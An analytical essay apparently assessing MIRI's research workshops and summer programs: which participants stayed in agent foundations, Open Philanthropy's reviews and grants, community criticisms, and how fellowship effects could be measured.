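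Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists a recent paper on "factored space models" by Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Holger Dell and three others. The paper is about causal relationships between descriptions of a system at different levels of detail. Dell, a computer scientist then at Saarland University in Germany, had attended the last introductory workshop in August 2015. Bourgon's review of that year credited him, Garrabrant, Eisenstat, LaVictoire and Lee with joint unpublished results on logical counterfactuals. Dell is not one of the four in the table because one joint paper does not show that agent foundations is his main field, though a looser definition would include him.

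The same survey lists John Wentworth, who attended the 2019 summer program, among the researchers working on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. It estimates that one to ten full-time-equivalent people work on this. In a field that small, even three or four former participants account for a noticeable share of the research.

### Kosoy's laboratory

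Kosoy attended one introductory workshop, in May 2015, while working for a company called Metaqube. She then became a paid research associate at MIRI but never joined its full-time staff. She now leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and also lists the mathematics faculty of the Technion, in Haifa, as an affiliation.

CORAL has two researchers, Kosoy and Alex Appel, a former MIRI intern. Its goal is a mathematical theory of agents that would let people prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that a method of aligning AI works. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes three areas of research. The first is how a learner can use the fact that the world is made of reusable parts, which may explain why deep learning works as well as it does. The second is agents that reason about their own thinking and can avoid "traps", mistakes that cannot be undone.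 The third is how several learning agents behave when they interact.

The laboratory spent about $400,000 in the year before Kosoy wrote her funding request. The money came from the British government's research agency ARIA, a donor lottery, two funds that support AI safety work, and MIRI. MIRI paid its grant directly to Kosoy, so it was still supporting at least one of its former associates. Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher, but the request raised nothing on the site where she posted it.

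One of her recent papers shows how far some of this work has moved into ordinary computer science. In standard online learning, an algorithm sees cases one at a time, predicting a label for each and then learning the right one. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) lets the algorithm predict a set of labels instead. For example, it might predict where a car will be in a second. Physics does not determine what the driver will do, but it limits how fast the car can speed up, so the best prediction is a set of possible positions.

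Let *h*(*x*) be the set of labels that the true rule allows in case *x*. If the algorithm predicts the set *α* and the label *y* occurs, the prediction is correct when

*y* ∈ *α* ⊆ *h*(*x*).

The predicted set must contain the label that occurred and no label that the true rule forbids. Without the second requirement, the algorithm could always succeed by predicting every label. Kosoy calls failing the first requirement overconfidence and failing the second underconfidence.

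One of her examples shows why this is harder than ordinary learning. There are 1,024 lamps, one of which is always on when anyone looks, while each of the others may be on or off. The algorithm does not know which lamp is always on. If it predicts "on or off" for that lamp, it makes an underconfidence mistake, and seeing the lamp on does not reveal the mistake. It can instead predict "on" for every lamp it has not yet seen off. Each time one of these turns out to be off, the algorithm makes an overconfidence mistake but rules out that lamp. In the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes, and no algorithm can guarantee fewer. In ordinary online learning, an algorithm choosing among 1,024 rules never needs to make more than 10 mistakes, because it can predict so that each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining rules.

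Kosoy's main result is that every such problem belongs to one of three classes. Over *N* cases, the smallest number of mistakes that an algorithm can guarantee either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly like the square root of *N*, or grows in proportion to *N*. Over a million cases, the best algorithm for a problem in the middle class would make about a thousand mistakes at worst, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ordinary online learning has only the first and last classes.

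Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* is connected to agent foundations through its use of hypotheses that describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism uses sets of probability distributions for the same purpose, and Kosoy notes that the two approaches could be combined. *Ambiguous Online Learning* appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, according to the reference list of *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). Leading researchers had called MIRI's problems too informal in 2013. That criticism doesn't apply to a paper like Kosoy's, though its readers need not care about AI alignment.

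### From logic to machine learning

Leike worked on a similar problem before he moved to machine learning. He attended one workshop in 2013 and another in 2015, by then at the Australian National University. In his review of 2015, Malo Bourgon credits Leike with showing how to solve the "grain of truth problem", a long-standing question in game theory.

Suppose two players play a game repeatedly, and each tries to learn the other's strategy by assigning probabilities to possible strategies. A player can learn the other's actual strategy only if it gave that strategy some probability at the start, a condition called the grain of truth. But each player is trying to predict someone who is just as good at predicting, so the actual strategies may be too complicated to be among those either player considers.

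Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had developed "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about agents that can consult the same device. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used them to describe players that do include one another among the possibilities they consider, and presented the result at a 2016 conference on AI. Such players can come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither would gain by changing strategy alone. All four researchers had attended a workshop in 2013. CORAL is now using infra-Bayesianism to try to avoid the same problem, so work on it has continued after several of the people who first studied it at MIRI moved on.

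Leike later became co-leader of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at the company (Fortune, 2024). He also said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed (MIRI, 2024). These reasons for leaving OpenAI do not explain why he had earlier moved from logic to machine learning.

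The same newsletter announced Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had been to seven MIRI workshops between 2012 and 2017, more than almost anyone outside its staff. His long contact with MIRI led him to a rival approach to the same problem, and by the last workshop MIRI was comparing its agenda with his.

Two other participants are not among the 69 because they came to the programs later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the two most popular posts of the 2019 writing day, joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024, according to *Fortune*. Alex Turner attended MIRI's 2018 joint workshop for interns while he was an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He then shared first place in a round of the AI Alignment Prize with Garrabrant and Demski. By June 2024, readers of MIRI's newsletter were discussing him as a critic of MIRI. One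 thought Turner was out-arguing MIRI's paid staff while writing unpaid in his spare time. Another disagreed and thought MIRI should focus on policymakers rather than critics like him.

Hubinger was already working on machine learning when MIRI hired him in 2019, so he would probably not have counted as a recruit to agent foundations even then. He is one of the seven hires not checked. Steinhardt, Hilton, Victoria Krakovna and Owain Evans, who are among the 69, were not checked either. Krakovna returned in August 2016, while she was at Harvard, for a workshop on machine learning and AI safety, which shows what interested her then but not what she does now.

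### MIRI's former researchers

Of MIRI's first six full-time researchers, Soares became executive director after fourteen months and Garrabrant stayed for eight and a half years. The workshop rosters give a rough idea of how long the other four were there.

| Researcher | Joined full time | Last roster under MIRI's name | Later roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | April 2014 | November 2016 | none |
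| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | April 2017 | none |
| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | April 2017 | November 2017, "independent" |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | November 2016 | November 2017, UC Berkeley |

If the last column lists their employers correctly, Taylor and Critch each spent less time working full time at MIRI than they did between their first workshop and their appointment. MIRI had also assigned Critch, LaVictoire and Taylor to its short-lived machine learning agenda. None of the four appears in the table above for 2025 or 2026, and the rosters do not record why anyone left.

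Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat both reached MIRI indirectly. Benson-Tilsen was a paid associate in 2015, attended two workshops in 2016 while at UC Berkeley and was on MIRI's staff by November 2017. Successive rosters list Eisenstat at Twitter, UC Berkeley, Google and finally MIRI, all within two and a half years. In 2018 the two found a way to build a logical inductor's beliefs into an ordinary Bayesian prior, though MIRI remarked that this was arguably cheating because the prior had to query the inductor repeatedly.

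### The academics

Most of the visitors in 2013 came from universities, and many of them made only a brief visit to the field. Will Sawin, then at Princeton, came in July and December. The mathematical physicist John Baez and the philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore came once each. None of the three appears on a later roster, though their present research was not compared with MIRI's problems for this count. Nothing suggests that they had ever planned to change fields.

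Others continued for a few years without leaving their university. Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at Cambridge, became one of MIRI's paid associates and received $36,750 from the Future of Life Institute to study self-reference with Fallenstein. In 2015 they used a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next. The chain works as long as no task can be passed down it forever. Bourgon took this as some evidence that a system can trust another that reasons in the same way, if their internal states differ. Kumar returned for the workshop on type theory in April 2016, but he is not on any later roster.

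### What went with staying

Confirmed stayers are more common among people who came to more than one workshop, but the difference could easily be luck. Between 2012 and 2018, 32 of the 69 attended at least two of the workshops with named rosters, and three of those 32 are confirmed to have stayed. Kosoy is the only confirmed stayer among the 37 who came once. If four of the 69 were picked at random, at least three would be repeat visitors about one time in four.

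The comparison also depends on when we stop counting visits. Garrabrant came back only after MIRI had hired him, so his repeat attendance was a result of staying. By the end of 2015, 19 people had come more than once, and one of them (Demski) is a confirmed stayer (5%), compared with three of the 50 who had come once (6%). Early enthusiasm did not always last. At a party during the April 2013 workshop, Qiaochu Yuan, a visitor from Berkeley, explained the Löbian obstacle to about 50 guests (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Greetings from The Executive Director*). Yuan came to two more workshops, but to none after May 2014.

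Writing on forums is harder to compare, because nobody has gone through the posting history of all 69. Garrabrant posted on LessWrong almost two years before his first workshop, and Eisenstat announced his MIRIx meetings on a LessWrong mailing list. But Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev had done some of the forum's best-known work on decision theory, and neither is confirmed to have stayed, though nobody has checked. Soares also joined MIRI through his writing on LessWrong, and he later gave up hope in this kind of research.

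There is no sign that having a PhD made recruits more likely to stay in agent foundations. MIRI counted 15 people with PhDs among its 35 participants in 2013 but did not name them, so nobody can calculate what share of those with and without PhDs stayed. When the four who stayed first came, two were at universities and two at companies, and Garrabrant was still a doctoral student. Critch and LaVictoire both had PhDs in mathematics when MIRI hired them, and by the end of 2017 both had left its rosters or were listed elsewhere.

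Paid part-time research is much more closely linked to staying. MIRI's review of 2015 lists five of the 69 as paid research associates: Armstrong, Demski, Garrabrant, Kosoy and Kumar. Three of the five are confirmed stayers, compared with one of the other 64. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Anyone who compares four people with 65 others in enough ways will find a difference that seems striking, and the checks on the other 64 could still change the result. MIRI also chose its associates from people already doing good work on its problems. Demski and Garrabrant had worked on logical uncertainty for years before MIRI paid them, and might have continued without the money.

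## How much of this did the programs cause, and were they worth it?

MIRI's programs probably did more to speed up careers in agent foundations than to start them. Most of the recruits whose histories we know were interested in MIRI's problems before they went to Berkeley, though several gave up good careers elsewhere to work there. Nobody followed up the people MIRI turned away, so we have no reliable estimate of how many researchers the field would have had without the programs.

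A program can help a field by finding people who would have joined anyway, persuading people who would not have, or making researchers better at their work. If ten participants become researchers and seven would have done so anyway, the program has added three researchers, plus any time it saved the other seven and anything it taught all ten.

### People who would have come anyway

At least three of the four workshop participants known to have stayed in the field (Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat) had started working on its problems before their first workshop. However, Eisenstat was already organising a MIRIx group by then.

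A program can mainly offer people like these time for research and others to work with. Garrabrant had a full-time job at MIRI sixteen months after his first visit, and a colleague there helped him complete logical induction. Without MIRI he might have worked on the problem more slowly, or finished his doctorate and moved on to something else.

MIRI also deserves some credit for the recruits who came through LessWrong, since Yudkowsky founded the forum while working there. But MIRI earned that credit through the outreach it gave up in 2013, not through the workshops that followed. In the strategy discussion MIRI published, Yudkowsky said he wanted to leave as much community growth as possible to CFAR. The workshops recruited from a readership that MIRI had spent years building and now relied on others to maintain.

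### People who would not

MIRI had its best chance of changing someone's mind with people who didn't already know it. About half of the 23 promising applicants who attended a workshop in 2013 had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. MIRI did not name them, so outsiders cannot find out what they did next.

MIRI's own assessment suggests that few of the researchers it introduced to its agenda took up the subject. In MIRI's review of 2013, Luke Muehlhauser judged the year's workshops and written problems against three goals. He wrote that they had identified people to hire and led to progress on open problems. They had also exposed many new researchers to the agenda, but this produced less independent work than he had hoped.

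The lessons Muehlhauser drew from the year help explain why. He wanted more experienced participants, and the top researchers MIRI hoped to work with often told him that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough. He called the review personal and qualitative, and he was judging a strategy he had led, so his admission of disappointment is more convincing than his list of successes.

Jessica Taylor's career is a clearer case of MIRI changing what someone did. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she writes that after her master's degree she had offers from MIRI and from Google, where she would have done machine learning research. She had also considered a doctorate. She chose MIRI despite the lower pay because she thought alignment was more important and wanted to work with ambitious people who took Yudkowsky's Sequences seriously.

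Nate Soares also left Google to work at MIRI. These moves are evidence that a job at MIRI could change a career, but a workshop was only one step towards the job. Taylor was already interested before attending a workshop, since she had arrived at several of the ideas in the Sequences independently.

The summer program had a more direct effect on Evan Hubinger. He came in 2018 as a programming intern interested in type theory, and left with the question behind "Risks from Learned Optimization". He was already involved in effective altruism, so he might have reached AI safety by another route, but probably not with that question and the paper's co-authors. In his case, the program added a researcher on machine learning rather than agent foundations.

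### Better researchers

There is even less evidence about whether the programs made people better at research. In 2013, first-time participants gave a median satisfaction score of 8.5 out of 10. That score doesn't measure learning or later careers, since someone could enjoy the week without learning much, or learn a lot and never return to the subject.

The recruits' later work is indirect evidence, and Open Philanthropy reviewed some of it in 2016. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more hire would contribute. MIRI sent four papers and one unpublished result. The papers were by Demski, Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Kosoy, Kumar, Soares and Taylor, all of whom had attended a research workshop. The review was therefore close to an outside assessment of the workshops' most successful recruits, but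 it could not separate what they learned at MIRI from the ability they already had.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI unusually hard to evaluate, so it put much more work into the review than a grant of this size would normally need. Its four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah, and two of them read each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student.

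Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. He and Christiano reviewed logical induction, the unpublished result, after MIRI presented it to them in person. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

Christiano, Steinhardt and Dewey had all attended MIRI's workshop in April 2013, so the workshops had helped inform some of the people best able to judge MIRI's research, including people who doubted it. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy suggested he might understand the alignment problem more deeply. His past collaboration with MIRI may also have made him more sympathetic, and Open Philanthropy had avoided older papers partly because he might have worked on them.

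The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-reference in a theorem prover, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially better. This criticism applies to the programs too, because MIRI brought together young researchers with few senior people to guide them.

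Open Philanthropy also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, so this objection is stronger now than in 2016.

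Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. It was unsure of its own technical judgement, and it wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem and the time MIRI had spent on the review. It also thought MIRI would get more technical people thinking carefully about AI safety, without generally drawing them away from places where they would do more good.

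That was supposed to be the workshops' main value, but Open Philanthropy presented it as a guess. Taylor's account fits the guess fairly well, since she expected her work at Google to matter less than alignment. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had often put off mainstream AI researchers, making them more dismissive of alignment or afraid of being associated with MIRI if they worked on it. A full count of the people MIRI brought into the field would have to subtract those it deterred, who are much harder to find.

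### MIRI's reply

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) published the predictions he had made before the reviews. For three of the four papers, he thought outside reviewers would most likely respond "meh", with probabilities of 57% to 65%. He was too pessimistic about Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which he gave only a 10% chance of a good review.

Soares agreed that two of Garrabrant's papers on logical uncertainty were not especially compelling on their own. They interested MIRI because together they exposed the conflict that logical induction later resolved. MIRI looked for easy results in places where academics had little reason to look, so its best work might not impress a reviewer who judged it by difficulty.

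MIRI also expected lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made substantial progress. If it was right to expect this, the reviews were weak evidence. Suppose you think MIRI's research is equally likely to be good or poor, and expect lukewarm reviews 80% of the time if it is good and 90% if it is poor. After such reviews, the probability that it is good falls only from 50% to 47%. But a research group that expects lukewarm reviews even for good work needs another way to convince outsiders.

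Yudkowsky suggested a different standard in an email that Soares attached to his reply. He thought the immediate benefit of safety research came mostly from stating problems clearly enough that people could see they were unsolved. He expected simple ideas to win over future graduate students, while methods that made real systems safer might take much longer. By that standard, a large part of the research's purpose was to persuade people, so the lack of independent work after the 2013 workshops is evidence against the research as well as the recruitment.

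Soares thought the underlying disagreement was about AI. He thought aligning a powerful system that nobody understood in a principled way would be much harder than the advisers expected. He was also more hopeful than they were that basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI people built first. The value of bringing someone into agent foundations depends on both questions, and better data on participants' careers would not settle either one.

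### The later grants

Open Philanthropy's support grew quickly after 2016.

| Year | Grant | Period | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | one year | Review of five results, plus MIRI's wider influence |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years | Praise for logical induction; less concern about appearing to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | two years | Combined judgements of a committee |
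| 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years | Combined judgements of a committee |

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives two reasons for the first increase. An outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI safety grants by then, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

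In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI welcomed this as a more favourable view of its technical work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance, but it was more confident than before that the research had at least some chance of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so unlike other work on AI safety.

Three years after the first workshops, people who had come through them produced a result that impressed a leading outsider. This is the best argument that the recruits' work justified the effort of finding them, but it rests on one result and one reviewer's opinion, and the programs were only partly responsible for the result.

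We can learn less from the later grants. The 2019 grant was partly for the summer fellows program, the workshops for computer scientists and the internships, but Open Philanthropy reported no new study of them. It saw much the same pros and cons as before, and used a committee's combined judgements to set the amount.

It followed the same procedure in 2020. MIRI (2020) said the new grant and the rest of the 2019 money would cover about 60% of its predicted budgets for two years. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided $1.46 million of the new grant. Eight months after the announcement, MIRI reported that its main private research had largely failed. The four grants total about $14.6 million, but they can't be used to measure how well MIRI recruited.

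### What the programs cost

The early workshops were cheap. In 2013 MIRI expected to spend about $5,000 on a typical one, and even several times that amount would have been little compared with a researcher's salary. The greater demand was on participants' time. The four one-week workshops that year took up to 43 person-weeks, nearly a full working year for one person, and some of that time came from the few people who could already do the research.

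The workshops were probably worth it as a way of choosing staff. By the end of 2015, MIRI had hired five of the 34 outside participants after seeing them work on its own problems. If the workshops helped MIRI avoid even one bad hire, that could have covered their cash cost. By MIRI's own account, they were less successful at creating an independent field.

Whether the programs were worth it depends on what participants would otherwise have done, and on whether agent foundations will help anyone build safer AI. Someone who thinks the field is a dead end should count a talented recruit as a loss, unless the recruit later moved to more useful work. MIRI's leaders now have little hope that the field will produce results in time, but they could still reasonably think the workshops were a good bet in 2013, when they expected to have longer.

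### One community

MIRI found many of its recruits on LessWrong, through CFAR and among effective altruists. This saved time, because those people already understood why MIRI cared about its problems. But it also made MIRI less likely to meet good researchers who disliked the community or had never heard of it. According to a transcript MIRI published, Holden Karnofsky asked in 2013 whether MIRI was attracting the right people, and Yudkowsky replied that it wanted people who did research rather than influenced others. His reply didn't address whether one community had enough of them.

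Later programs mixed training with selection for jobs. In *AIRCS Workshop*, a rejected applicant describes attending one of the workshops for programmers explicitly to get a job at MIRI. On the last night, he listened to a recruiter talk about how hard it was to find good people, which he found extremely awkward because he had still not heard whether MIRI wanted him. He supposed that staff avoided rejecting people while they were still there. A staff member replied that he had needed to talk to his colleagues before deciding.

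The awkwardness may have been hard to avoid. CFAR's methods work best when people discuss their doubts and bad habits openly, but a job candidate has reason to hide them. MIRI could have reduced the conflict by telling every participant before the workshop whether it was assessing them, and by keeping what they said in the reasoning classes out of its hiring decisions.

Taylor made more serious criticisms in October 2021. She had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and did some of her best research in those years. But as MIRI became more secretive, it told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. People also tried hard to persuade her that AI as capable as humans was coming soon, and discouraged her from publishing her own forecast. She suspected MIRI would not have hired her if she had been more inclined to resist its views.

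She also described "debugging", conversations in which one person tries to find and fix another's psychological problems. In her experience, people with more status debugged people with less. She had heard that at CFAR, these conversations sometimes got mixed up with disputes over who should leave the organisation.

Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and spent one to two weeks in hospital. She wrote that at least three other people close to MIRI or CFAR had also needed psychiatric hospital care. She acknowledged it was hard to hold the organisations responsible for cases among people who did not work there, and warned against blaming individuals. Even so, she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university.

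Several people responded, and Taylor added some of their corrections to her post. Soares clarified that the plan for averting disaster that Taylor had attributed to MIRI was one example, not a fixed plan. Anna Salamon of CFAR said that people there had usually accepted those who did not want to change themselves.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disagreed with Taylor about the cause. He argued that most of the crises involved a separate circle of people who recruited from the same social network and encouraged distrust of MIRI and CFAR. He admitted he did not have hard evidence for every point. Taylor responded that December in *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021). By then, readers' votes favored Alexander's account, with 382 points for his comment and 61 for her original post, down from more than 200.

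These accounts don't show how common such experiences were, and they are mostly about work and social life around MIRI, not the research workshops. But they describe a risk in the way MIRI recruited. For some people, the same community provided colleagues, friends, housemates and a sense that their work might decide the future, so they risked losing much of this at once if they disagreed with it. MIRI counted hires and papers in its annual reviews but gave no figure for this kind of harm.

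### What better evidence would look like

Newer AI safety fellowships have begun to study their alumni. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, received 123 replies to an alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025. It warns that answering was voluntary and that successful alumni were more likely to reply. It treats their views on what MATS did for them as opinions, not controlled estimates.

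Response rates matter because people who do not reply may differ from those who do. Suppose half of a program's alumni answer a survey, and 80% of them work in AI safety. The true share could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the other alumni do, to 90%, if all of them do. Tracking MIRI's workshop participants has the same problem, since most of the 69 visitors from 2013 and 2015 have not been checked.

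The results also depend on definitions. MATS reports in its summary that 50% to 80% or more of respondents worked for AI safety organisations, but its figures for individual cohorts run from 83% to 100%. When MATS asked respondents what had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. In the summary, MATS ranks connections and CVs ahead of skills, which is true if we add up all the answers about contacts and credentials, but skills were the most common single answer.

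Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles, so it did not depend on replies. It covers 647 participants and alumni from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. About 80% of the alumni appeared to be working in AI safety. Clay classified people using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition, and calls the result directional.

His method has a different selection problem, because it misses anyone who did not list the fellowship. People who left AI safety may have less reason to list it. MIRI's workshop rosters are a better starting point in this respect, since they include participants whether or not they later mentioned attending.

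None of these studies measures what a program caused. A fellowship could have an 80% retention rate because it changes people's careers or because it admits people who have already chosen that career. Clay lists the share of people who would have entered the field anyway as an open question and says he does not yet know how to answer it.

One way to estimate a fellowship's effect would be to follow the people who narrowly missed a place. For its summer 2026 program, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers. In the final stage, mentors ranked their applicants, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. The last people to get offers and the first on the waiting lists were probably similar, so a later difference between their careers would be fairly good evidence of the fellowship's effect.

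A study could follow 100 people from each group for two years. If 60 of those with offers and 45 of those without were then working in AI safety, the offers would have added about 15 people. The other 45 would probably have entered the field anyway. This estimate applies only to borderline candidates. People on the waiting list may also join another fellowship, in which case the comparison would measure the advantage of MATS over the alternatives, not over having no fellowship.

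MIRI had a similar opportunity in 2013, when 37 of the 60 applicants it had judged promising did not attend a workshop. Tracking all 60 afterward would have taken little effort, but the two groups were too small for a comparison to settle much. If 20% of those who attended and 10% of those who did not had later joined the field, that would have been about five people and about four.

A longer study could have combined several years of workshops and summer programs. MIRI could also have drawn lots among applicants it considered equally good, at least in 2018, when more than 170 people applied for the summer program's 30 places. A lottery would have made the applicants who got in comparable to those who didn't. To measure skill as well as careers, MIRI could have given both groups the same small research problem a year later and asked reviewers to judge the results without knowing who had attended.
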